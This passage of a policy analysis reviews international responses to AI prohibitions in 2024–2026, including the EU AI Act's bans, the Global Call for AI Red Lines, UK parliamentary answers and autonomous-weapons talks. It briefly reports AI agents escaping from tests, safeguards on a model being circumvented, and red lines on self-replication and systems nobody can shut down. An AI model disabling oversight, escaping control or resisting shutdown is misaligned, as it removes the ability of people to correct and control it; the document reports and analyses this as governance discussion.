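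A Senate committee approved Brazil's AI bill on 5 December 2024, five days before the date set for the full vote (Zanatta and Rielli, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, 2024). The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the deputies' version was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). In *Brazil's AI Act*, the law firm Barbieri Advogados expected the bill to slip to 2027 if it did not pass by August, because of the October elections. The deputies could still change the list of bans.

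The EU had a chance to press the point that same week, when Virkkunen was in Brazil and due to sign a digital cooperation agreement in São Paulo on 12 June. According to Axios, the agreement covered connectivity, data and "other digital priorities".

Kazakhstan copied more and finished sooner, with a law that follows Article 5 closely on manipulation, on exploiting people's age or disability, and on rating people by their social behaviour. But the EU's bans depend on the institutions that enforce them. An independent data protection authority can investigate a ministry, and a court can overrule it. Kazakhstan's courts and regulators are much less independent of the government, and a ban that does not apply when another law permits the practice will not restrain a government that controls the legislature.

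Vietnam's drafters started with a European-style category of "unacceptable risk", then replaced it with a list of forbidden acts. Some of the bans protect individuals, such as the one on exploiting children or disabled people, while others protect the state, such as the one on fake content that seriously threatens national security. The most unusual ban, which has no equivalent in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, is on obstructing or disabling the means by which people supervise and control an AI system. This ban regulates people's conduct and not the model's, so an engineer who disabled a shutdown mechanism would break the law, but a model that did so unprompted would not clearly put anyone in breach.

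South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, after the EU's law had entered into force, but did not copy the European bans. Korean campaigners wanted a set of prohibited uses, but the Assembly chose duties such as risk management for AI that affects people's rights or safety, labels on generated content, and safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no bans either.

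The pattern of adoption reflects poorly on EU diplomacy. South Korea and Japan have digital partnerships with the EU but declined to adopt its bans, while Kazakhstan, which has no such partnership, adopted several. Similar wording does not always prove European influence, since UNESCO's members had rejected social scoring in 2021. For Brazil and Kazakhstan, though, the resemblance is too detailed to be a coincidence.

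Foreign legislators may also have good reasons to leave out parts of Article 5. Yadav questions whether the EU should restrict technologies that barely exist, such as manipulation through devices that connect to the brain, and considers some of the Act's categories too rigid. A government that wants to attract AI companies may see little benefit in banning something that nobody sells there.

### Selling abroad what the EU forbids at home

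The EU's export rules weaken its case for these bans. A Dutch company may sell a school in Jakarta a system that infers pupils' emotions from their faces, even though it may not sell that system to a school in Rotterdam.

Parliament tried and failed to stop such exports. Amendment 147, adopted on 14 June 2023 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, would have extended the Act to European providers that sell or supply banned Article 5 systems outside the Union. The drafting was awkward, because the Act elsewhere defines "placing on the market" as supplying the EU market, but the intention was clear. The amendment covered only banned practices, so European companies could still have exported high-risk systems without meeting the EU's safeguards.

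The clause disappeared in the negotiations with the Council. The final list of those the Act covers, available from the legal information service Better Regulation, includes importers but not exporters. The AI Omnibus amended the article containing this list in 2026 but did not add exporters.

During the negotiations, Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International accused legislators of a "flagrant double-standard". He said in *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* that they presented the EU as a world leader in ethical AI while letting companies export technology that the legislators considered too dangerous for Europeans. He said that China had used surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in programmes aimed at Uyghurs, and that police in occupied East Jerusalem had used Dutch cameras.

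The charge is largely justified, although the EU does regulate some exports. Since 2021 European companies have needed a licence to export some surveillance technology, and authorities can require one for other products if the buyer may use them for repression. Commission guidance from 2024 discusses facial and emotion recognition in this context. But these controls cover tools specially designed for covert surveillance, which may leave out an openly visible camera system. Authorities also decide case by case, so they can still approve the export of a product that the EU treats as unacceptable at home.

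The EU has long banned exports of equipment useful only for executions or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs, whether or not buyers can find it elsewhere. Defenders of the final text can argue that other governments are entitled to make their own rules and that Chinese or American suppliers would replace European ones, but the EU has not accepted that reasoning for that equipment.

The AI Act's legal basis may have contributed. The ban on torture equipment uses the EU's powers over trade, whereas the AI Act relies mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, which is a weaker basis for controlling exports. That would be a reason to write a separate export law, but the Commission has not proposed one.

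An export ban might have little practical effect, because few European companies lead in these technologies, but its diplomatic effect would be larger. At present, if the EU asked another government to outlaw emotion recognition in schools, that government could reply that European companies are free to supply it.

### American opposition and Virkkunen's reply

The United States opposes the spread of European digital law in general. Its government has repeatedly called EU action against American technology companies "discriminatory", according to Markeviciute. In December 2025 it refused visas to Breton and other Europeans involved in countering hate speech and disinformation online. In June 2026 the Commission assigned Virkkunen to discuss its digital cases against American companies with Washington, according to a Handelsblatt report summarised in *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog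 mit USA führen* (2026).

The United States took the argument to the G20 group of large economies, which it chaired in 2026. At a ministerial meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios launched the "Carolina Principles". *USA tlačí na mírnější regulaci AI* (Nová) explains that governments that accept the principles should look first to existing law and write new rules only where AI creates a truly new situation. American officials also planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

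The principles resemble Britain's 2023 White Paper, which also relied on existing law and regulators. A government that followed the principles strictly would have trouble justifying a list like Article 5, since discrimination and privacy law already cover part of what that article bans.

Elon Musk told the same meeting that in the EU "things are generally default illegal". That is wrong about the AI Act, which prohibits ten practices and leaves other uses of AI legal, some with conditions. Most American criticism is about online speech and the cost of rules, and few American companies would publicly defend social scoring.

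Virkkunen, who attended the meeting, replied that the two sides were closer than they appeared. She said in Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) that American safeguards often arrive through court cases but address "very similar concerns". She also said there were hundreds of state rules on AI, according to Stan's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (2026). Stan gives the example of Meta's August settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

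That settlement concerned social media, but AI bans themselves provide better evidence for her argument. In 2022 Clearview AI settled a case under an Illinois privacy law and accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database of faces. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids public bodies to use AI for social scoring, in terms very similar to the EU's, and prohibits AI intended to encourage people to harm themselves. Texas, a conservative state, enacted this part of the EU's list of bans while the federal government was urging other countries not to adopt them.

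The similarities have limits. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and only after someone has been harmed and has sued. Clearview could still sell to police forces outside Illinois, whereas Article 5 forbids anyone to build such a database with AI for use in the EU. State laws also differ, and the Texas ban on social scoring does not cover federal agencies.

Virkkunen's other example was testing before release. The EU was working on a framework for this and discussing it with G7 partners. The Trump administration already had a voluntary scheme that could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. Neither the EU framework nor the US scheme specified a test result that would forbid a release.

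She was more ambitious in October, after AI agents had escaped from tests. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that she called for international rules and expected countries reluctant to regulate AI to reconsider "fairly soon". She was talking about safeguards for powerful models and did not ask those countries to adopt the bans in Article 5.

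## Answers to the calls for global red lines, September 2025 to July 2026

While EU diplomats were leaving the bans out of their agreements with other countries, campaigners asked every government to agree on a common list by the end of 2026. They launched this appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. Over the next ten months, the EU and the UK neither rejected the idea nor took it up.

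### What the campaign asked for

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organise the campaign. It asks governments for an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats, but the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples.

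Six of the ten proposed red lines would ban particular uses of AI. They would forbid governments from letting AI decide on nuclear launches, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, or using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They would also ban passing an AI off as a human, using AI to make child sexual abuse material or manipulate minors, and manipulating whole populations with systems more persuasive than any human expert. The other four would limit how AI systems behave, and cover cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down.

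The EU had already banned social scoring when the campaign began. In 2026, both the EU and Britain outlawed AI tools for making child abuse images. Neither has enacted any of the four behaviour limits.

The behaviour limits differ in strictness. The self-replication limit would prohibit companies from even developing a system that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. The cyber-attack limit would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that sold such an agent to approved customers could argue that it had kept control, so this limit is closer to a risk threshold.

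The campaigners want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent international body to oversee it. Governments would write the list into national law and license advanced systems. The body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that companies everywhere complied.

They also proposed a timetable in which governments could endorse the first red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and define more at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers could open treaty negotiations.

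### Who signed in Europe

The signatories include two members of the European Parliament: Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, and Mary Robinson, a former Irish president, also signed, as did two members of the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025) reports that the signatories welcomed the EU's legislation but thought a patchwork of national and European rules could not control a technology that crosses borders.

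No government signed, and none of these people could commit one. The European Commission, the Council of the EU, the member states and the British government do not appear to have published any formal reply, although EU and British representatives attended the campaign's workshops. The appeal's open list of prohibitions let people with different priorities sign it, but gave ministers no specific prohibition to accept or refuse, which may have made a reply easier to avoid.

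The British government acknowledged the danger. At a UN Security Council meeting that month, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, warned in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that "superintelligence is on the horizon". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

### What British ministers meant by "red lines"

Ministers used the campaign's phrase, "red lines", to mean other things. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised "red lines" for the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for testing new products under relaxed regulation. Hansard shows that he meant existing laws, such as those on consumer safety and workers' rights, which the scheme could not suspend.

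On 3 February 2026 Lord Leong, answering for the government in the Lords, used "red lines" in a sense closer to the campaign's. According to Westminster Brief (2026), which republishes parliamentary debates, he said that the AI Security Institute tested frontier models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception". Supporters of red lines want to forbid these behaviours, but Britain had not done so, and Leong was describing what the institute tested for.

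He had faced a direct request for a ban a month earlier, in a Lords debate on 8 January, when the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, pointed out that the institute examined what models currently do rather than what they should do.

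Harding's precedent was the committee on human fertilisation that Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. It proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos, when researchers could keep them alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted 40 years. The precedent is a good answer to Rishi Sunak's argument that governments must understand a technology before they legislate, because the committee set the limit well before scientists could reach it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a limit in days is easy to check and testers still disagree about how to measure deception.

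Leong did not take up either proposal. In the debate, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he cited the institute's tests of more than 30 models and Britain's work on "responsible global norms". "Safety is not about stopping progress", he said. He acknowledged that American companies were the main providers of frontier models, and that Britain had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to secure access to them.

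### The India summit

The campaign's first target date was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain had other aims for the summit, and the UK government announced beforehand in *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) that Lammy and Narayan would promote AI's benefits for jobs and public services. It also announced £58 million of support for AI in developing countries. Lammy mentioned "robust and fair safety standards" but no prohibition.

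The EU, Britain, the United States and China all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The text officials circulated in Brussels beforehand, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times, does not mention the word "risk", and prohibits nothing. At Bletchley, many of the same governments had warned of catastrophic harm from AI.

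Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, endorsed the Leaders' Declaration for the Union at the AI summit in India. The European Commission's press release *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) reports that she also opened an office to connect Indian technology workers with European employers and launched a competition to build large "sovereign" European models. In it, she presented the summit as a chance to show Europe's progress towards becoming an "AI Continent".

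Narayan thought the change of subject was an improvement. On 25 February he gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published it in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He called Bletchley a remarkable moment of British leadership but "a very insular, elite conversation", in which about 250 people had discussed very long-term risks. In Delhi, he said, 250,000 people had talked about harms they were already experiencing, and he had discussed child safety and violence against women with other governments. He also said Britain had helped Yoshua Bengio launch the new edition of his international report on AI safety in Delhi.

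His preference for addressing present harms is defensible and suits some bans on particular uses of AI, but it leaves little room for limits on AI behaviour, which mostly concern harms that have not yet happened. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which British regulators could block an AI system before its release, Narayan's main example was the law on automated decisions about people. He said that in most other areas regulators checked compliance after release.

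### Two direct questions in Parliament

On 20 May 2026 an MP told Narayan that voluntary commitments were insufficient, given warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological weapons. The MP asked for concrete steps "to introduce enforceable, internationally agreed standards".

In his reply, which Westminster Brief reproduces, Narayan said that British regulations already applied to AI "at the point of use" and that the Crime and Policing Act had given ministers powers over illegal content from chatbots. He also said that the AI Security Institute had put Britain "at the frontier internationally" in thinking about policy. He neither supported nor rejected enforceable international standards.

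Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, then asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, since the institute's testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that many of those images were illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy".

In the Lords on 16 June, a peer asked more specifically whether ministers would tell the institute "to develop red lines for AI systems deployed in the UK", including those the government used, and put them in the promised AI bill. According to Hansard, the minister answered that developers respected the institute, that it had early access to models, and that it was studying alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. She then talked about the government's £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and its work with existing regulators, but did not say whether the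 institute would draw up red lines.

Another peer wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister said regulators in each sector were "best placed to know what those risks are". That is reasonable for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but much less convincing for a model that might copy itself out of its developer's computers, because no sector's regulator is responsible for that risk.

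The phrase "point of use" explains much of this evasiveness. Narayan had used it in April in a written answer to a question about independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. A government that regulates AI at the point of use can ban particular uses, but limits on what developers may build have to apply earlier. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls for governments to set such limits even before developers know how to meet them, as nuclear regulators do with power stations. Narayan left room for exceptions, saying only that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use.

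### Washington cuts off access

The Lords exchange of 16 June took place because the United States had just restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable (a version of Mythos with added safeguards). One peer said President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to block access for anyone who was not an American citizen. Another understood that officials had acted because of security flaws, and that American companies had lost access too. The minister agreed that the models were unavailable worldwide. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, but nobody in the debate gave that explanation.

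The British institute had tested both models before their release. A peer said the institute had found ways around Fable's safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but did not address that claim. Britain had no power to stop the models, which Washington had stopped within hours.

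This could have strengthened the case for international red lines, because the American decision followed no published limit and foreign governments had no say in it. With a treaty, those governments could have known in advance what would justify withdrawing a model.

Most peers instead asked how Britain could keep its access to frontier AI or build its own. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". On 23 June Lord Markham asked how ministers would secure reliable access to important models, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, pointed to the hardware plan and a fund for British AI companies. According to Hansard, Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe then said that international agreements depended on China and the Americans, and that the Americans preferred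 leading the world to regulating it. Lloyd replied by describing Britain's sovereignty strategy and did not discuss how to persuade either country.

Britain had set up its Sovereign AI Unit before the restriction, so the American decision strengthened an existing policy. Its effect on Brussels is harder to show, because the Commission was already promoting sovereign models in February and had made its plans for European computing power even earlier. By July, however, dependence on the two AI superpowers had become a central theme of the UN talks, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

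### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

In May 2026, during preparations for those talks, the EU came fairly close to the campaign's position. In *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a diplomat speaking in New York for the Union and its member states called for "a baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails", chiefly international human rights law. She added that trust could not depend on companies assessing themselves, and that outsiders must be able to examine AI systems independently. The statement supports something like two of the campaign's pillars, binding rules and verification, but names no practice that states should prohibit.

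The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, had asked governments to commit to red lines at the meeting and had asked the co-chairs to include them in the official outcome.

Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU. In his speech, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he said EU law intervened only "where the risk is too high or unacceptable". That is the AI Act's language, but Viola did not mention the Act's bans or suggest that other countries adopt them. He promoted Europe's planned computing centres and a "sovereign AI ecosystem", and did not repeat the demand for binding principles.

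Viola also argued that political debate was moving faster than the evidence, and that a new UN scientific panel should supply the facts first. Sunak had made a similar argument in 2023. Ursula von der Leyen had herself offered a counterargument at Bletchley, where she said that nobody could ever test complex algorithms exhaustively.

Britain does not appear to have published a statement of its own from Geneva. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the Lords on 4 June that Britain "led on" the Dialogue. When the Bishop of Leicester asked on 23 June whether ministers would press at the Dialogue for common standards on labelling AI-generated content, Lloyd promised only to share "best practice". On 16 July, ten days after the meeting opened, the government answered a Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to a bill on "regulation for growth".

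United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* listed red lines among the priorities for global action. The recurring themes in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* include unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, but not red lines. A co-chairs' summary does not commit any government to action. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline.

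### Opposition, low priority or lack of leverage

Outright opposition is the least likely explanation for the silence. No minister or commissioner argued in these exchanges that international prohibitions would be wrong. The EU had its own list of bans and asked for binding guardrails in May, and British ministers spoke approvingly of red lines. Britain's policy of regulating AI at the point of use conflicted with limits on AI behaviour, but ministers never used it to argue against an international ban, such as one on self-replication.

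Lack of leverage was an obstacle to a treaty, as Lord Brooke said. But a government can call for an agreement it cannot impose, so this does not explain why neither government endorsed the idea. Dependence on American models may still have made British ministers cautious. They wanted early access to those models for the institute and reliable access for British companies, and a public demand for prohibitions might have annoyed the American developers and the White House.

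The evidence best fits the explanation that prohibitions were a low priority. The EU and the UK both had a chance to raise them in Delhi and again in Geneva, but their published statements were mainly about growth, access and sovereignty. Narayan openly welcomed the move away from long-term risks. The need for agreement among 27 governments probably also weakened the EU's wording, since both of its UN statements spoke for every member state. But that cannot be the whole reason, because the same 27 governments had accepted the word "binding" in May.

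## Autonomous weapons: European and British positions up to the November 2026 review conference

States have discussed one item on the campaigners' list, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, in Geneva for more than a decade. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 they failed to open negotiations on a treaty, although at least 14 EU members had asked for talks on an instrument.

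### Two definitions and what each would ban

The UN definition cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors and software determine what it attacks and when.

Britain uses a much narrower definition. The United Kingdom's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* applied the term "fully autonomous" to weapons that work without "context appropriate human involvement", or whose actions no human is responsible and accountable for. It said that Britain had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that "no state should develop or deploy such systems".

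The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives into it and explodes. It meets the UN definition because nobody approves the individual attack. It probably falls outside the British one, because an officer decides where and when to launch it, knows what kind of target it seeks and answers for the result.

A ban on everything in the UN definition would therefore outlaw weapons that armed forces have used for decades, including guns that defend ships against missiles, while a ban on what Britain calls fully autonomous weapons might outlaw nothing. The government also holds that accountability can never pass to a machine, so by its own reasoning no weapon can operate outside human responsibility. The only remaining limit is the requirement for "context-appropriate" human involvement, which has no fixed minimum. The government says this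 involvement must result in "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use, but it requires only enough control to satisfy Britain's own policies, ethical principles and legal obligations.

Britain's statement about what no state should do is worded like a red line, since it rejects these weapons whatever their military value. But it is not binding, and each government would decide for itself how much human involvement to require in its weapons.

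### The two-tier approach

States that want a treaty usually start from the broad definition, but most do not propose to ban everything it covers. Under their "two-tier" approach, a treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war (international humanitarian law) and regulate the rest. These laws require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions, and they forbid attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The treaty would prohibit a weapon if no commander could use it without breaking these laws, for instance because nobody can predict what it will hit.

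Suppose a warship's crew switches on an automatic gun at sea when they expect a missile attack. The gun fires only at objects approaching at a missile's speed on a collision course, and a sailor watching the screen can stop it. It selects and attacks targets without human approval, but the crew can foresee what those targets will be. A two-tier treaty would allow the gun but regulate where and for how long the crew may leave it running.

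Suppose instead that an army releases a swarm of small drones over a town for a week to attack anyone who looks and moves like a fighter. The treaty would prohibit this system. Its software keeps changing its targeting criteria after launch and cannot reliably recognise a wounded soldier or someone trying to surrender, both of whom the law protects. The commander has no radio contact with the drones and cannot know who will be in the streets on the fifth day, so nobody can weigh the likely civilian harm before an attack.

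Most disputes would concern weapons between these extremes, such as a drone that searches for tanks. If the drone flies for twenty minutes over a battlefield that civilians have left, its commander can predict the effects fairly well. Sending the same drone over a populated district for two days would be much harder to justify. A treaty could limit flying time and search area, which investigators can measure, whereas a bare requirement of "meaningful human control" would give them much less to check.

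The draft rules that diplomats had developed in Geneva by 2025 would require "appropriate human judgement and control". They contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, an omission the British campaign group Article 36 criticises in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, also wants such a ban. Under a treaty without it, an army could justify using a more predictable version of the swarm.

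### Why the AI Act does not apply

The EU's AI Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for rules on lethal force. The Framework Convention also excludes defence.

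The word "exclusively" matters for companies that sell to both military and civilian customers. A firm that sells target-recognition software only to the German army has no duties under the Act. If it sells the same software to a city's police force, the police version must comply with the Act, including the bans in Article 5.

The one binding EU rule on autonomous weapons restricts only EU spending. The European Defence Fund, worth almost €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, may not pay for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against people, though it may fund defences against them. A member state can still build such weapons with its own money without breaking EU law.

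### Parliament, the Union and the member states

The European Parliament has taken the firmest position, in two resolutions that do not commit the Union. The first, passed by 566 to 47 in September 2018, urged the member states and the EU's institutions to work towards a legally binding international ban on autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The second, passed by 364 to 274 in January 2021, called for an EU strategy to prohibit them. It also covered many other uses of AI, so the smaller majority does not necessarily show weaker support for a ban.

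The EU is only an observer in the CCW, so it cannot join or block a consensus, though its 27 member governments can. In common statements, those governments have long said that humans must make decisions to use lethal force and remain accountable for them, and that the laws of war apply in full. Britain could accept all of that. For years the statements did not call for a treaty, because the EU governments disagreed about one.

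Austria has led the supporters of a binding treaty. With Brazil and Chile it proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, and it later sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and hosted a large conference in Vienna in April 2024. Ireland also wants a binding treaty. France and Germany preferred a political declaration when the formal talks began in 2017. By 2022 both supported a version of the two-tier approach, but they wanted to outlaw only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, a category almost as narrow as Britain's.

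In September 2025 Brazil told the CCW's expert group, on behalf of 42 states, that the draft rules were ready for negotiation. Fourteen EU members joined the statement, including Austria, Ireland, France, Germany and Italy. Poland and the Netherlands did not, though the Netherlands was chairing the talks. The 42 states asked for "an instrument" without specifying whether it should be binding, so France and Germany could support negotiations without promising to accept a treaty.

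### Britain's case for existing law

The British government believes that the laws of war have "no gap" on autonomy. They apply to every weapon, whatever its technology. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful, and to provide commanders with legal advisers. The government also says that autonomous systems could protect civilians better by giving commanders better information.

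British policy calls for human involvement throughout a weapon's life but does not require a person to approve each attack. Officials specify and test the weapon, trained operators use it within known limits, and commanders are accountable for the outcome.

The argument that a treaty would add nothing because existing law already bans such weapons is persuasive for the extreme case of the swarm over the town, but much less so for the drone that hunts tanks. A commander cannot tell from a general duty to take precautions whether two days is too long, and two governments could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. Governments rarely publish these reviews, and the United States is not a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them.

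States have also added specific bans before. In 1995 the CCW's parties prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and Britain accepted the ban. The laws of war already applied to those weapons. Ministers could reply that a blinding laser is a distinct kind of weapon, while autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

In its December 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee said it was surprised that Britain had no working definition of autonomous weapons. It thought that adopting one would help ministers make policy and take a full part in international talks. The committee suggested treating a weapon as fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets without further input from an operator. It also wanted Britain to lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

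The government replied in February 2024 that it would not adopt a definition. It argued that many people wanted one as a first step towards a legal ban on certain systems, and that such a ban would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. This objection was franker than the claim that existing law is enough, because a treaty that only repeated existing law could hardly threaten British defence.

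The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the policy but sounded more ambitious. That September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly that armed forces were using AI "without agreed rules". In June 2025 the International Development Committee, a committee of MPs, recommended that Britain take the lead in creating an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Ministers marked their response "Agree", according to the committee's *Protection not permission* (2025). The committee published the response on 5 September 2025, the same day that Brazil delivered the statement by 42 states in Geneva calling for negotiations. Britain did not join the statement.

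Ministers had not strictly contradicted themselves, since an instrument can be non-binding. In 2023 Britain, the United States, Poland and others had proposed draft articles that restated existing law. But joining Brazil's statement would have committed Britain to very little. Article 36 also points out that in May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement in New York praising the CCW as the best chance of progress. The group considers that joint statement an attempt to prevent discussion elsewhere.

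The strongest argument for Britain's position is that a treaty without Russia and the United States would not restrain either of them. The minister Stephen Doughty said that the CCW's conclusions "will have the most meaningful impact" because it is inclusive, expert and consensus-based, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025). But consensus also allows the states with the most to lose from a ban to veto it.

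### The votes in New York

No state can veto the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, but they are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on the subject every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
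| 2025 | Completion of the draft rules, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly later adopted the first three resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour. Britain and most EU members voted for all three. No EU member voted against any of them, though Poland abstained in 2024 and 2025. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third.

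*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents in 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. No EU member voted against that resolution either, nor did Britain. These votes commit governments to little, because the resolutions leave open whether an instrument would be binding. Britain could therefore vote in 2025 for a text that looked forward to negotiations, two months after it had declined to call for them in Geneva.

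### Ukraine and rearmament

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave European governments reasons both to want autonomous weapons and to fear them. Jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, so a drone that finds its own target has an advantage. By August 2026 there were also reports from Ukraine of civilian deaths linked to such weapons (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

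The war hardened attitudes to arms control on the EU's eastern border. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Poland's abstentions in New York fit that pattern, but Finland, which gave notice of leaving the mine treaty in July 2025, joined the call for talks on autonomous weapons two months later.

Rearmament does not explain the differences between governments either. Asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, began his answer with Britain's plans for networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" (Westminster Brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). But France and Germany were rearming too, and in March 2026 both were working with Britain, Italy and Poland on a low-cost air-defence weapon (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous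 Weapons*, 2026). Of those five partners, only France, Germany and Italy had joined the 2025 call for negotiations.

Britain was already arguing in 2015 that existing law made a ban unnecessary, and the war gave it another reason for that position. France and Germany moved closer to negotiations during the war.

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what would follow it. By September, 76 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rules, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half its membership.

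In October Austria, Belgium and Ireland, together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of those talks. Their proposal did not specify what the protocol would forbid. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Belgium warned that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

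The conference began with a dispute over the EU's participation. Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to stop them from speaking altogether if any state complained that an observer had made a political statement. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that the target was the EU, an observer that had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto". Britain sided with the EU and said a late slot "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also objected to the conditions. Russia nevertheless blocked the agenda on the opening day.

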